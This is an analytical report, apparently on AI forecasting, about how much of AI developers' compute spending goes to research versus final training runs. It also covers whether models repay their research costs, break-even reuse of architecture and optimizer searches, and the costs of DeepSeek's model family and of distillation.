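### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company behind the leaders should be able to skip many experiments. It can read their publications, hear rumours, study how their models behave or train on their outputs. Just knowing that something is possible helps it decide where to look. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs than OpenAI does.

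MiniMax fits this prediction. Its share is 22.6 percent, compared with OpenAI's 9.6 percent, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling from Claude on a large scale. Z.ai, at 12.3 percent, doesn't clearly fit. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies with such uncertain figures aren't enough to show whether the prediction holds. The evidence is arguably even weaker, because without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about the same as Z.ai's.

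The final run's share of spending is also an awkward measure of what a follower saves, because copying can reduce spending on both the experiments and the final run. If a leader spends 900 on experiments and 100 on the final run, a follower that learns a more efficient recipe might spend 90 and 10. Its total would be a tenth of the leader's, but the final run's share would still be 10 percent.

Z.ai spent about one twenty-third as much as OpenAI on R&D compute, and MiniMax spent about one thirty-fifth as much. Some of the difference could come from savings through copying, and some surely comes from building less ambitious models. A better test would compare how much a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same capability, and how much later the follower got there.

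### What the newer filings add

Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would provide more data. OpenAI filed for its sale confidentially in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders can't read its filing yet. Anthropic published its filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or 66 percent, went to training, research and the company's internal use of Claude. A year earlier the figure was at least $1.2 billion out of $2.33 billion, or 52 percent.

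Anthropic treats its compute as one pool and doesn't disclose the split, so we can't calculate a fourth multiplier from the filing. If its final runs took the same share of spending as those of the other three companies, they would have cost between about $570 million and $1.3 billion in those six months. These estimates may be too high, because the $5.93 billion they are based on includes staff using Claude for their ordinary work, which is neither training nor research.

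At OpenAI, by contrast, R&D's share of compute spending has fallen. It was about 74 percent in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that R&D and inference each took roughly half in 2025. This shift affects forecasts that start from a company's total compute budget, because it can change the multiplier from spending on final runs to total spending. OpenAI's final runs took about 7 percent of its compute spending in 2024, so the multiplier was about 14. If final runs took the same share of R&D spending in 2025, it would have been about 21.

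### Does a model earn back its research costs?

If sales of earlier models cover the cost of experiments, a developer can keep expanding its research without asking investors for more money. Otherwise, its progress depends on how long investors will fund the losses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that each model is profitable if treated as its own company. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and the next year earns $2 billion more than it costs to run. If the developer spends $5 billion on its next model that year, it reports a $3 billion loss for the year, even though the first model made a $1 billion profit overall.

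Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes much the same claim. They tested it on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI's finances aren't available model by model, so they counted everything the company sold during those four months and called it the "GPT-5 bundle". These are their estimates after a revision in March 2026, in which they raised the cost of inference and lowered that of marketing:

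| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference, including free users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the products | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| R&D in the four months before release | $5 billion |

The bundle made a gross profit of about 30 percent of revenue, but roughly broke even once the other running costs were included. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate deal, which probably left OpenAI with a loss even before counting R&D.

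Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on R&D in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute and $4.6 billion on staff. They attributed to GPT-5 only the spending between the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April and GPT-5's release in August. Spending was growing during the year, so they assigned this period 35 percent of the annual total, or about $5 billion, which is two and a half times the gross profit.

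GPT-5 might have earned back its R&D spending if it had lasted longer. OpenAI's gross profit in December was about $600 million a month, so another five months at that rate would have been enough. But GPT-5.2 replaced it, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. When Sevilla and colleagues added GPT-5.2 to the bundle, gross profit rose to about $4 billion and R&D to more than $7 billion. They thought three more months of sales might be enough to break even.

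Later audited accounts suggest a wider gap. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on R&D in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). If 35 percent of that was spent between April and August, the estimated R&D cost of GPT-5 rises from $5 billion to almost $7 billion. However, the accounts may define R&D more broadly than Sevilla and colleagues did.

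GPT-5's profit or loss depends on how much of the research we charge to it. If we count only the compute for final runs, and assume they took the same 9.6 percent of R&D compute as in 2024, they cost about $280 million over those four months. The gross profit is seven times that. If we count all $5 billion of R&D, GPT-5 loses $3 billion. It breaks even if we charge 40 percent of the R&D to it and the rest to later models.

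Sevilla and colleagues recognise that there is no clean way to choose. Work on o1 and o3 probably helped GPT-5, and work on GPT-5 will probably help its successors. If the same fraction of each year's research carries over, a fast-growing company passes on more dollars' worth of research than it inherited. On that assumption, GPT-5's fair share was less than the full $5 billion, but outsiders can't tell whether it was as low as $2 billion.

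Anthropic's filing is more favourable to Amodei's claim. In the first half of 2026 the company earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. Free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million by Tom's Hardware's estimate, which leaves about $13.3 billion. Compute for training, research and internal use cost $5.9 billion to $6.6 billion over the same period, and much of that was presumably for models it hadn't released yet. The models it was selling came largely from earlier research, when it spent less on compute. Revenue from those models seems to have comfortably covered the compute used to develop them, even after partner fees and marketing reduce the $13.3 billion to about $10.8 billion.

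Anthropic also made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter, its first, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. This is more than Amodei's argument requires, because it means that sales covered all of the quarter's operating costs, including research on future models. Over the full six months, the company still made an operating loss of $693 million. (Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge that reflected its rising valuation.)

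Anthropic's good second quarter of 2026 may not be typical. The company buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand for Claude grew so quickly that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 that quarter. That ratio could fall again when new capacity arrives. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the company's commitments at $895 billion through 2045, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030.

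OpenAI is in a much weaker financial position than Anthropic, whose customers have begun to pay for its research. OpenAI still relies on investors to fund much of its own. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to investor documents cited by the *Wall Street Journal* and summarised in Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*.

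Many of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for hardware whether or not it uses it. If sales are lower than expected, researchers could run experiments on the spare chips at little extra cost, although the company would have less money to order chips for later years.

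## Experiments: reusing the results of a search for better architectures and settings

Company accounts add all of a developer's experiments together, so they can't show what any one search cost or how much it saved later. Researchers have published both figures for a handful of searches. From these we can calculate a break-even number, which is how many times developers must reuse a result before the search has paid for itself:

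break-even number = cost of the search ÷ saving per reuse

In the earlier example, where research cost 900, a recipe that saved 30 on each later model would break even at 30 models. The break-even point matters for forecasts because it helps predict who will fund the search. Developers have a commercial reason to run a search long before anyone trains a transformative system if it recovers its cost after a few reuses, but whoever funds a search that needs millions of reuses has little hope of getting the money back.

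### An 88-fold dispute about one search

In 2019, David So and two colleagues at Google published an automatic search for a better Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their program trained 15,000 candidate designs on a translation task and dropped more than 13,000 of them early, which cut the total from 3.6 billion training steps to 979 million. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winning design, the Evolved Transformer, matched a large standard Transformer with 1.6 times fewer FLOP.

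Two years before that review, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the search's emissions. The paper multiplied the 979 million steps by the time a large Transformer takes per step on eight Nvidia P100 chips, which came to 274,120 hours. It then used the chips' power draw and the average emissions of US electricity to calculate 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about what five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. Training one large Transformer without any search emitted 192 pounds.

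Patterson's team included So and both of his co-authors, so it knew exactly how the search had run. It put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

| Estimate | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues | 284 | |
| With the smaller candidates that So's team actually trained | 15.2 | 18.7 times |
| With Google's own chips and data centre | 3.2 | about 4.7 times |

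The larger correction fixes a misunderstanding. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every candidate was a full-size model, but So's team had used a smaller Transformer and an eighth of the data per step. Each step therefore needed one chip instead of eight and took less than half as long. The smaller correction reflects a different scenario, since Strubell and colleagues had based their estimate on an average US data centre. Google's chips did about 3.3 times as much work per watt, and its data centre used less energy for cooling.

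In the same table, Strubell and colleagues also calculated that the search would take 32,623 hours on one of Google's TPU chips, within 10 hours of the figure Patterson and colleagues later gave (32,633). Strubell and colleagues couldn't convert this into emissions because Google hadn't published the chip's power use.

Better measurement accounts for the whole 88-fold gap, but it doesn't settle which models the search's energy should be counted toward. Strubell and colleagues listed the search under the heading "Training one model". Patterson and colleagues replied that researchers run such a search once for each combination of problem area and set of possible designs, then reuse the result in many models. They compared it to designing an efficient light bulb on a supercomputer, where nobody would add the energy of the whole simulation to every bulb made.

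How much of the search is counted toward one model affects the energy estimate more than the measurement errors did. The search used 7,500 kilowatt-hours, while training one Evolved Transformer for translation on Google's chips used 30. Counting the whole search toward that one model multiplies its energy total by 251.

### How many reuses repaid it

A large standard Transformer used 40 kilowatt-hours on the same chips, so each reuse of the new design saved about 10 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, 750 translation models would have to reuse the design to save as much energy as the search used. Counting FLOP instead of energy lowers the number to about 500, because the new design saved proportionally more operations than electricity.

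Reusing a search's result in one large model can save as much as reusing it in many small ones. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot that took 232,000 kilowatt-hours to train, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search emitted. Their figure implies that a standard Transformer would have needed 50% more energy than Meena did, although on the translation task it needed only a third more. With the translation ratio, the saving falls to about 32 tonnes, which is still ten times the search's emissions.

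The same search took about 280 times as much compute as training the translation model, but less than 3 percent as much as training Meena. The ratio of research compute to final training compute is therefore of little use unless we know how large the final run was. In another small-scale example, Strubell and colleagues trained 4,789 models while developing a language-analysis system. This took 240,000 chip-hours, 2,000 times the 120 needed for one training run. Patterson and colleagues mention a later automatic search that used only about as much compute as the final training, and point out that developers can't run many full-length trials when each one takes a month.

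A search result can also be reused only until a better one replaces it. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that another architecture search in 2021 found Primer, which matched the original Transformer's quality 4.2 times faster. The Evolved Transformer, from the older search, was only about 1.3 times faster. After Primer, there was little reason to keep using the Evolved Transformer, even for those who hadn't yet recovered the cost of the search that found it.

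### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

Besides an architecture, a developer needs good settings, such as the learning rate, and settings that work well in small trials can work poorly in a large model. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the network's width (the number of units in a layer) grew from 256 to 8,192. The small network's best rate gave very bad results on the large network.

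This is because each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it, so the totals depend on the width. The typical size of a sum of n random numbers that average zero grows with the square root of n. If the best multiplier for scaling the sum to a useful size is 0.1 when n is 100, it is 0.01 when n is 10,000, and copying 0.1 would make the result ten times too large. But if we write the multiplier as α/√n, the best α is 1 in both cases, so we can find α with a small n and then use it for a large one.

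Training creates a similar problem. For example, a network with one hidden layer of width n might compute V·U times its input, where U and V are lists of n weights. One training step adds a multiple of U to V, so the output now includes a multiple of U·U times the input. U·U is a sum of n squares, so it grows in proportion to the width. Dividing V's learning rate by n cancels this growth.

Yang and colleagues make corrections of this kind for every layer, in a scheme called the Maximal Update Parametrization. It scales the starting weights and learning rates so that each layer changes at about the same speed whatever the width. The developer then follows three steps:

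1. Set up the large model with these corrections.
2. Make a much smaller version and search for the best settings on it.
3. Copy the settings to the large model and train it once.

A translation experiment tested this by giving each method the same amount of compute, enough for either 5 trials on the full-size model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. Across 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.33 with the small version and 35.00 with direct tuning. When the researchers copied settings without the corrections, training failed completely.

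They also applied the method to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The search used a version with 40 million parameters and took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The better settings therefore make up for the search in one pretraining run if they save at least 7 percent of the run's compute, or in seven runs if they save only 1 percent.

The actual saving may have been much larger. The tuned model beat the published model of the same size and performed about as well as one with 13 billion parameters, which would take roughly twice the compute to train on the same data. However, the tuned model also handled word positions differently and used more precise arithmetic, so the settings may not account for all of the improvement.

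With BERT, an older language model, the answer depends more on what the developer would have done otherwise. Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a small version, at about the cost of pretraining BERT-large once. Testing all 256 on BERT-large itself would have taken 256 full runs, so by that comparison the search paid for itself immediately. But other researchers had already published good settings, which anyone could use for free. Compared with those, the search roughly doubled the cost of BERT-large in return for a somewhat better model. (The same search also improved BERT-base, a smaller member of the family.)

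A search like this uses a smaller share of the total compute as models grow, because the small version of the model can stay the same size. If the settings had worked equally well for the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the search would have used about 0.3 percent as much compute as pretraining did.

### One network cut to fit many devices

An app developer may need a large image classifier for new phones and a small one for old phones. The usual approach is to design or train a separate network for each device, so the total cost grows with the number of devices. In *Once-for-All*, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019) instead trained one large network from which developers can extract smaller ones.

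The small networks share parameters with the large one, so improving one can damage another. Cai and colleagues therefore trained the largest network first. They then fine-tuned it to work with smaller kernels (the patches of an image that a layer examines at once), then with fewer layers, and finally with fewer channels per layer. During fine-tuning, they also used distillation, with the original large network as the teacher. The finished network contains more than 10^19 smaller ones.

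To choose among them, the researchers measured the accuracy of 16,000 networks and trained a small program to predict the accuracy of the rest. A search then uses these predictions and a table of speeds for the target device to find a suitable network, which takes negligible compute. The developer gets the network's trained weights along with its design.

Training the large network took 1,200 GPU-hours and collecting the accuracy data took 40, for a one-time total of 1,240. The table divides this total by the GPU-hours each of several alternatives needs per device, rounding up.

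| Alternative | GPU-hours per device | Devices needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 150 | 9 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 180 | 7 |
| ProxylessNAS | 500 | 3 |
| FBNet-C | 576 | 3 |
| MnasNet | 40,000 | 1 |

The comparison with MobileNetV3-Large is the most useful, because the extracted network ran equally fast on a Pixel phone and was slightly more accurate (76.0 percent versus 75.2 percent). The figure for MobileNetV3-Large doesn't include the resources used to design it. Including them would lower the break-even number.

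Fine-tuning each extracted network for another 75 GPU-hours raises its accuracy to 76.9 percent. This reduces the saving per device from 180 to 105 GPU-hours and raises the break-even point to 12 devices. A company that supports dozens of phones would easily exceed that, but a developer with only one or two devices would do better with an ordinary network.

### An optimizer trained on other training runs

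An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change a network's parameters after each batch of examples. People designed the usual ones, such as Adam, but in *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to do the job. As in Cotra's genome anchor, this training is a search for a small set of parameters that controls learning in much larger networks.

In the inner loop, VeLO trained a model from start to finish. The outer loop made small random changes to VeLO's parameters, measured how the changes affected the model's final error, and shifted the parameters in the direction that reduced it. Metz and colleagues repeated this on a huge variety of small tasks, which took about four weeks on up to 4,000 chips, or around 4,000 TPU-months. They acknowledged that this would be far too much compute for one task and hoped to spread it over many new ones.

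On the VeLO paper's own benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam on every task, even when Adam's learning rate was tuned. It was more than 4 times faster on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times faster on 14 percent. If VeLO were 4 times faster everywhere, it would save three-quarters of each run. To save as much compute as was used to train VeLO, people would have to use it on runs that would otherwise take 5,333 TPU-months in total.

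The number of runs needed to save as much compute as the search used depends on their size. Each benchmark model trains in under an hour on one chip, so it would take at least 3.9 million such runs. If each project would otherwise have tried 15 learning rates, as Metz and colleagues did for Adam, about 200,000 projects would be enough. With runs of 100 TPU-months each, 54 would be enough. All three figures are somewhat optimistic because the speed-up is measured in steps, and VeLO does more computation per step than Adam.

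An independent test the following year cast doubt on the saving itself. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five ordinary optimizers, left on their default settings, on four larger tasks from MLCommons, a public benchmark. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training error on only one task, training a network that analyses molecules. On image classification, its error was more than twice Adam's. It was also no faster at reaching a set level of performance.

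Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to enter the planned number of training steps, and that number can determine whether training succeeds. When they entered 75 percent of the allowed length, VeLO reached the target in time on a recommendation task but not on the molecule task. Entering 100 percent reversed both results.

Metz and colleagues had reported that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six MLCommons tasks. Oddly, the exception was the molecule task, where Rezk and colleagues found it did best. Differences in tuning and in the optimizers VeLO was compared with explain some of the disagreement, and Rezk and colleagues' four tasks are too few to settle how VeLO performs in general. But if VeLO saves nothing on the kind of model people want to train, reusing it will never make up for the compute used to train it.

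### OpenAI Five and its Rerun

The searches described so far produced a design, a group of settings or a training rule. OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2 shows what it takes to develop a whole system and then rebuild it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the game's world champions in April 2019. The system learned through reinforcement learning, mostly by playing against its latest version.

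Over ten months, the researchers kept changing the network, its inputs and the training process, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules. Starting again after each change would have cost too much, so they used a method they called surgery. They transferred the trained parameters into a modified network, adjusted them so that it played as well as before, and continued training. They did this more than twenty times.

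After the match, they trained a new network from scratch with the final design and settings, and called it Rerun.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Approximate FLOP | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |

Rerun took about a fifth as much compute to train as OpenAI Five and won more than 98 percent of its games against the final version. It was still improving when the researchers stopped training it. The surgeries had apparently left OpenAI Five with a lasting weakness, so reusing its parameters saved compute but made it less skilled.

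OpenAI couldn't have trained Rerun first, because the researchers learned from the long run which design and settings to use. A forecaster who leaves out that research would count 150 for a system as good as Rerun, while one who assigns all of it to the first such system would count 920, about six times as much. The 920 includes 770 for the long run, and any separate small experiments would add to it. If others had trained more copies of Rerun, it would have taken about five copies to bring each one's share of the 770 down to the compute used for its own training.

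Surgery, too, saves compute only if it replaces enough restarts. If each restart had used as much compute and time as Rerun, twenty restarts would have taken 3,000 petaflop/s-days and 40 months. The whole surgical run took 770 petaflop/s-days, slightly more than five restarts would have, so surgery was worthwhile if the project would otherwise have needed at least six. Berner and colleagues concede that they would probably have made fewer changes if every change had meant starting again. They also see little need for surgery when developers know the final task and environment from the beginning.

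### When a result doesn't transfer

All of these savings depend on the result working in the next model. A search on translation produced the Evolved Transformer, which also worked for a chatbot. VeLO was much less reliable outside its training conditions.

Metz and colleagues found that VeLO fell behind ordinary optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Few of its training tasks had involved models even 5 percent that large. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, training with VeLO was unstable and progressed more slowly per step than with an untuned standard optimizer, even though VeLO was given four times as much data at each step.

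Long runs caused a similar problem. VeLO had trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the properties of materials, it did far better than the usual optimizer in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than the usual optimizer and worse than in its own shorter runs.

VeLO also worked poorly when continuing to train an existing model, because it had only been trained on runs that started from random parameters. When it took over from another optimizer, the model's error immediately jumped. In reinforcement learning, a simulated four-legged robot walked less well when trained with VeLO than with Adam, and when VeLO was used with another training method, the robot learned only to stand still. These faults would be more serious now that developers get much of their progress from post-training. The tests are from 2022, though,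 and don't show how well a learned optimizer trained on larger models and longer runs would do.

Given these failures, VeLO's break-even calculation looks much worse. Large runs would have been the fastest way to recoup the compute used to train it, but VeLO handled them badly. It did best on small runs, and breaking even on those alone would take hundreds of thousands or millions of them.

Copying settings from small models has narrower limits. Yang and colleagues found that it doesn't work for settings that prevent a model from memorising its training data, because the best values depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. The best spread of starting weights also didn't transfer well between networks with different numbers of layers. They warn that settings may not carry over to different data or tasks, so a developer who changes the data might have to repeat part of the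 search.

When settings found on a small model don't transfer to a large one, the search can take much more compute. Finding the settings for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a reliable small model took 7 percent of the compute of a pretraining run, for a total of 1.07 runs. If the small model's best settings had not worked at full size and the developer had needed five full-size trials, the total would have been five runs, even if the best trial became the finished model.

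The first transformative model may well be larger than any model its developers have tested their recipe on. Forecasters who leave the search out of the model's cost are assuming that the recipe will still work at the new size. If it doesn't, the developers will have to search further, and they can't spread the cost of that extra search over earlier models, because none of them needed it.

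## Model families: many systems built from one pretrained base

A developer can reuse a trained model's parameters as well as its training recipe. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can load them and keep training, so a new model can start with everything the old one learned. This avoids much of the risk that a recipe won't transfer, as long as the new task draws on abilities the old model already has.

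Few developers publish both the cost of a base model and the added cost of the models built from it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, has published both, so we can calculate the cost of the first model, the average cost per model and the cost of the next one.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which reduces the number of operations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time on Nvidia H800 chips and prices it at an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour.

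| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total looks right for the stages it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.5 million chip-hours. That is only 10 percent below DeepSeek's figure. (The predicted cost is lower, at $2.9 million, because the formulas assume cheaper compute.)

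But DeepSeek states that its total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it contributes. V3 also benefited from research for an earlier model, V2, in which DeepSeek had tested two main parts of V3's architecture. The $5.576 million therefore covers P + f and includes nothing for R.

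### What R1 added

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). The researchers started from V3's base, without V3's post-training, and first trained a model called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning. For each maths, coding or logic problem, the model wrote 16 answers and a program scored them. The training algorithm then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this raised R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

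R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the researchers went back to the same base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 from the base model in the supplement to the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published later in 2025. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours ($202,000), creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000 ($10,000) and training R1 took 41,000 ($82,000). The $294,000 total excludes the roughly $6 million cost of the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

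R1's development therefore added about 5 percent to the cost of V3. This figure also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trials of the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, which gave it the confidence to train at full size. DeepSeek doesn't say what those trials cost.

### First, average and next cost for the family

R1-Zero can count as a product, because DeepSeek released it as a separate model, or as research toward R1, which inherited its reasoning abilities. R1's added cost is $92,000 if R1-Zero counts as a product and the full $294,000 if it counts as research.

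The table below treats it as a product, which makes V3, R1-Zero and R1 a family of three. DeepSeek hasn't published its research cost, so I use the multiplier of 8 from Z.ai's accounts. This would put the family's total R&D compute at $47 million, including $41 million for research.

| | Without research | With the assumed research |
|---|---|---|
| First model (V3) | $5.58 million | $46.7 million |
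| Average of the three | $1.96 million | $15.7 million |
| Next model (R1, once the others exist) | $0.09 million | $0.09 million |

With research included, the first model cost about 500 times as much as the next. DeepSeek had no V3 to build on in 2023, so a forecaster asking then when the company could afford a model like R1 would have needed a figure close to the one in the first row.

The three models are also less separate than the table suggests. During V3's post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into it from an R1-series model, whose training isn't included in V3's cost. R1's fine-tuning data in turn included some of V3's fine-tuning examples, and V3 graded some of the others. We can't say exactly how to divide the costs among the models, but it makes little difference here, because even moving the whole $294,000 to V3 would raise its cost by only 5 percent.

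### Distillation and what a small training bill leaves out

DeepSeek also used its reasoning data to train six smaller models that contain none of V3's parameters. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama 3 models. DeepSeek fine-tuned all six on the same 800,000 examples, about three-quarters of which contained worked solutions from a partly trained version of R1. Much of their reasoning ability therefore came from a different model family than their starting parameters did.

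DeepSeek doesn't report what the six students cost to train, but we can estimate it. The examples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, and DeepSeek trained each student on them two or three times. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. For the student with 32 billion parameters, this comes to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2,300 chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation. At $2 an hour, training that student cost less than $5,000, and training all six cost about $20,000.

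*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for several of these models on the 2024 AIME problems. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent, not far behind R1's 79.8, while Alibaba's own instruction-following model of the same size scored 26.7.

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to find the simplest way to make a reasoning model. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 chip-hours, or $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50 percent. It reached 56.7 percent when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. This method takes extra compute each time someone uses the model.

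The $14 covers only the last step, fine-tuning s1, and excludes earlier work such as Alibaba's pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, which also has 32 billion parameters, offers a rough comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts its training cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That is about 200,000 times the cost of fine-tuning s1.

The bill also leaves out the teacher, a reasoning model from Google's Gemini family, and most of the work of choosing the examples:

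1. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini write a worked solution to each.
2. They removed questions with errors or formatting problems, which left 51,581.
3. Two Qwen models attempted the questions, and Anthropic's Claude graded the answers. The researchers dropped every question that either Qwen model got right.
4. Claude sorted the remaining 24,496 questions by subject, and the researchers drew a varied sample that favoured longer solutions.

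Choosing the 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, lowered the AIME score by around 30 percent on average. Training on all 59,000 didn't give much better results than training on the chosen 1,000. The researchers could keep the final run so small because they had already used compute to find the right examples, and their comparisons required several more training runs.

Developers who do their own post-training also pay for experiments to find good settings, a cost the headline figure rarely includes. *Olmo 3* explains that post-training has less theory to guide it than pretraining, so the team had to run several experiments for each base model. For one stage of fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 chip-hours and would have cost $74,000, seven times what DeepSeek reports for all of V3's post-training. A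 developer that reported only the best of the four runs would leave out three-quarters of that cost.

### Learning from a competitor's model

The teacher can also belong to a competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

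MiniMax's prompts focused on coding and using software tools. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during this period, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

These are Anthropic's claims, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic relied on evidence such as IP addresses and account metadata, which outsiders can't easily check. It also used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much they improved MiniMax's models.

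The alleged 13 million exchanges are still far more than distillation seems to require. They are 16 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its six students, and 13,000 times the number used for s1. Yet they may have cost MiniMax little. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens (both invented figures), the total would be $390,000, or about 0.3 percent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

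MiniMax's accounts would include that $390,000 but none of what Anthropic spent developing Claude. If the allegations are true, some of the research behind MiniMax's models appears only in Anthropic's accounts. A forecaster who used MiniMax's spending to estimate the cost of a first model of that quality would get too low a figure.

### What we know about OpenAI's families

OpenAI doesn't publish a breakdown like DeepSeek's, but in May 2025 it said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year, each involving new post-training. GPT-4o and its updates therefore appear to be at least six models with largely the same pretraining.

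Until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). As a rough estimate, if GPT-4o's pretraining took 100 units of compute and each round of post-training took 1, the first model took 101 units, the six models in the family averaged 17.7 each, and one more update took 1. These figures exclude research.

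We know much less about the GPT-5 series. Forum users have tried to work out its ancestry from "glitch tokens", pieces of text that a model handles strangely, often because they were rare in its training data. One user inferred that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 built on GPT-4o's base model or its pretraining data, and that GPT-5.2 was something different. This is speculation, and the test can't settle whether these models share a base, because developers often use the same set of tokens for several generations and can reuse data without reusing a trained network.

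### When post-training replaces pretraining

GPT-5 shows how a change in training methods can affect how much models share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. From about September 2024, developers had new ways to train models to reason, and these made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could do a tenth as much pretraining and still get the same performance.

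It illustrates this with round numbers. Without the new methods, a model like GPT-4.5 might need $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With them, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would be enough. (GPT-4.5 probably cost considerably more than this, but the example concerns the ratio.)

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and experiment compute to take the obvious next step of giving GPT-4.5, or another large model, the new kind of post-training. Post-training needs a lot of testing, which takes longer and costs more on a large model, and competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something soon. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

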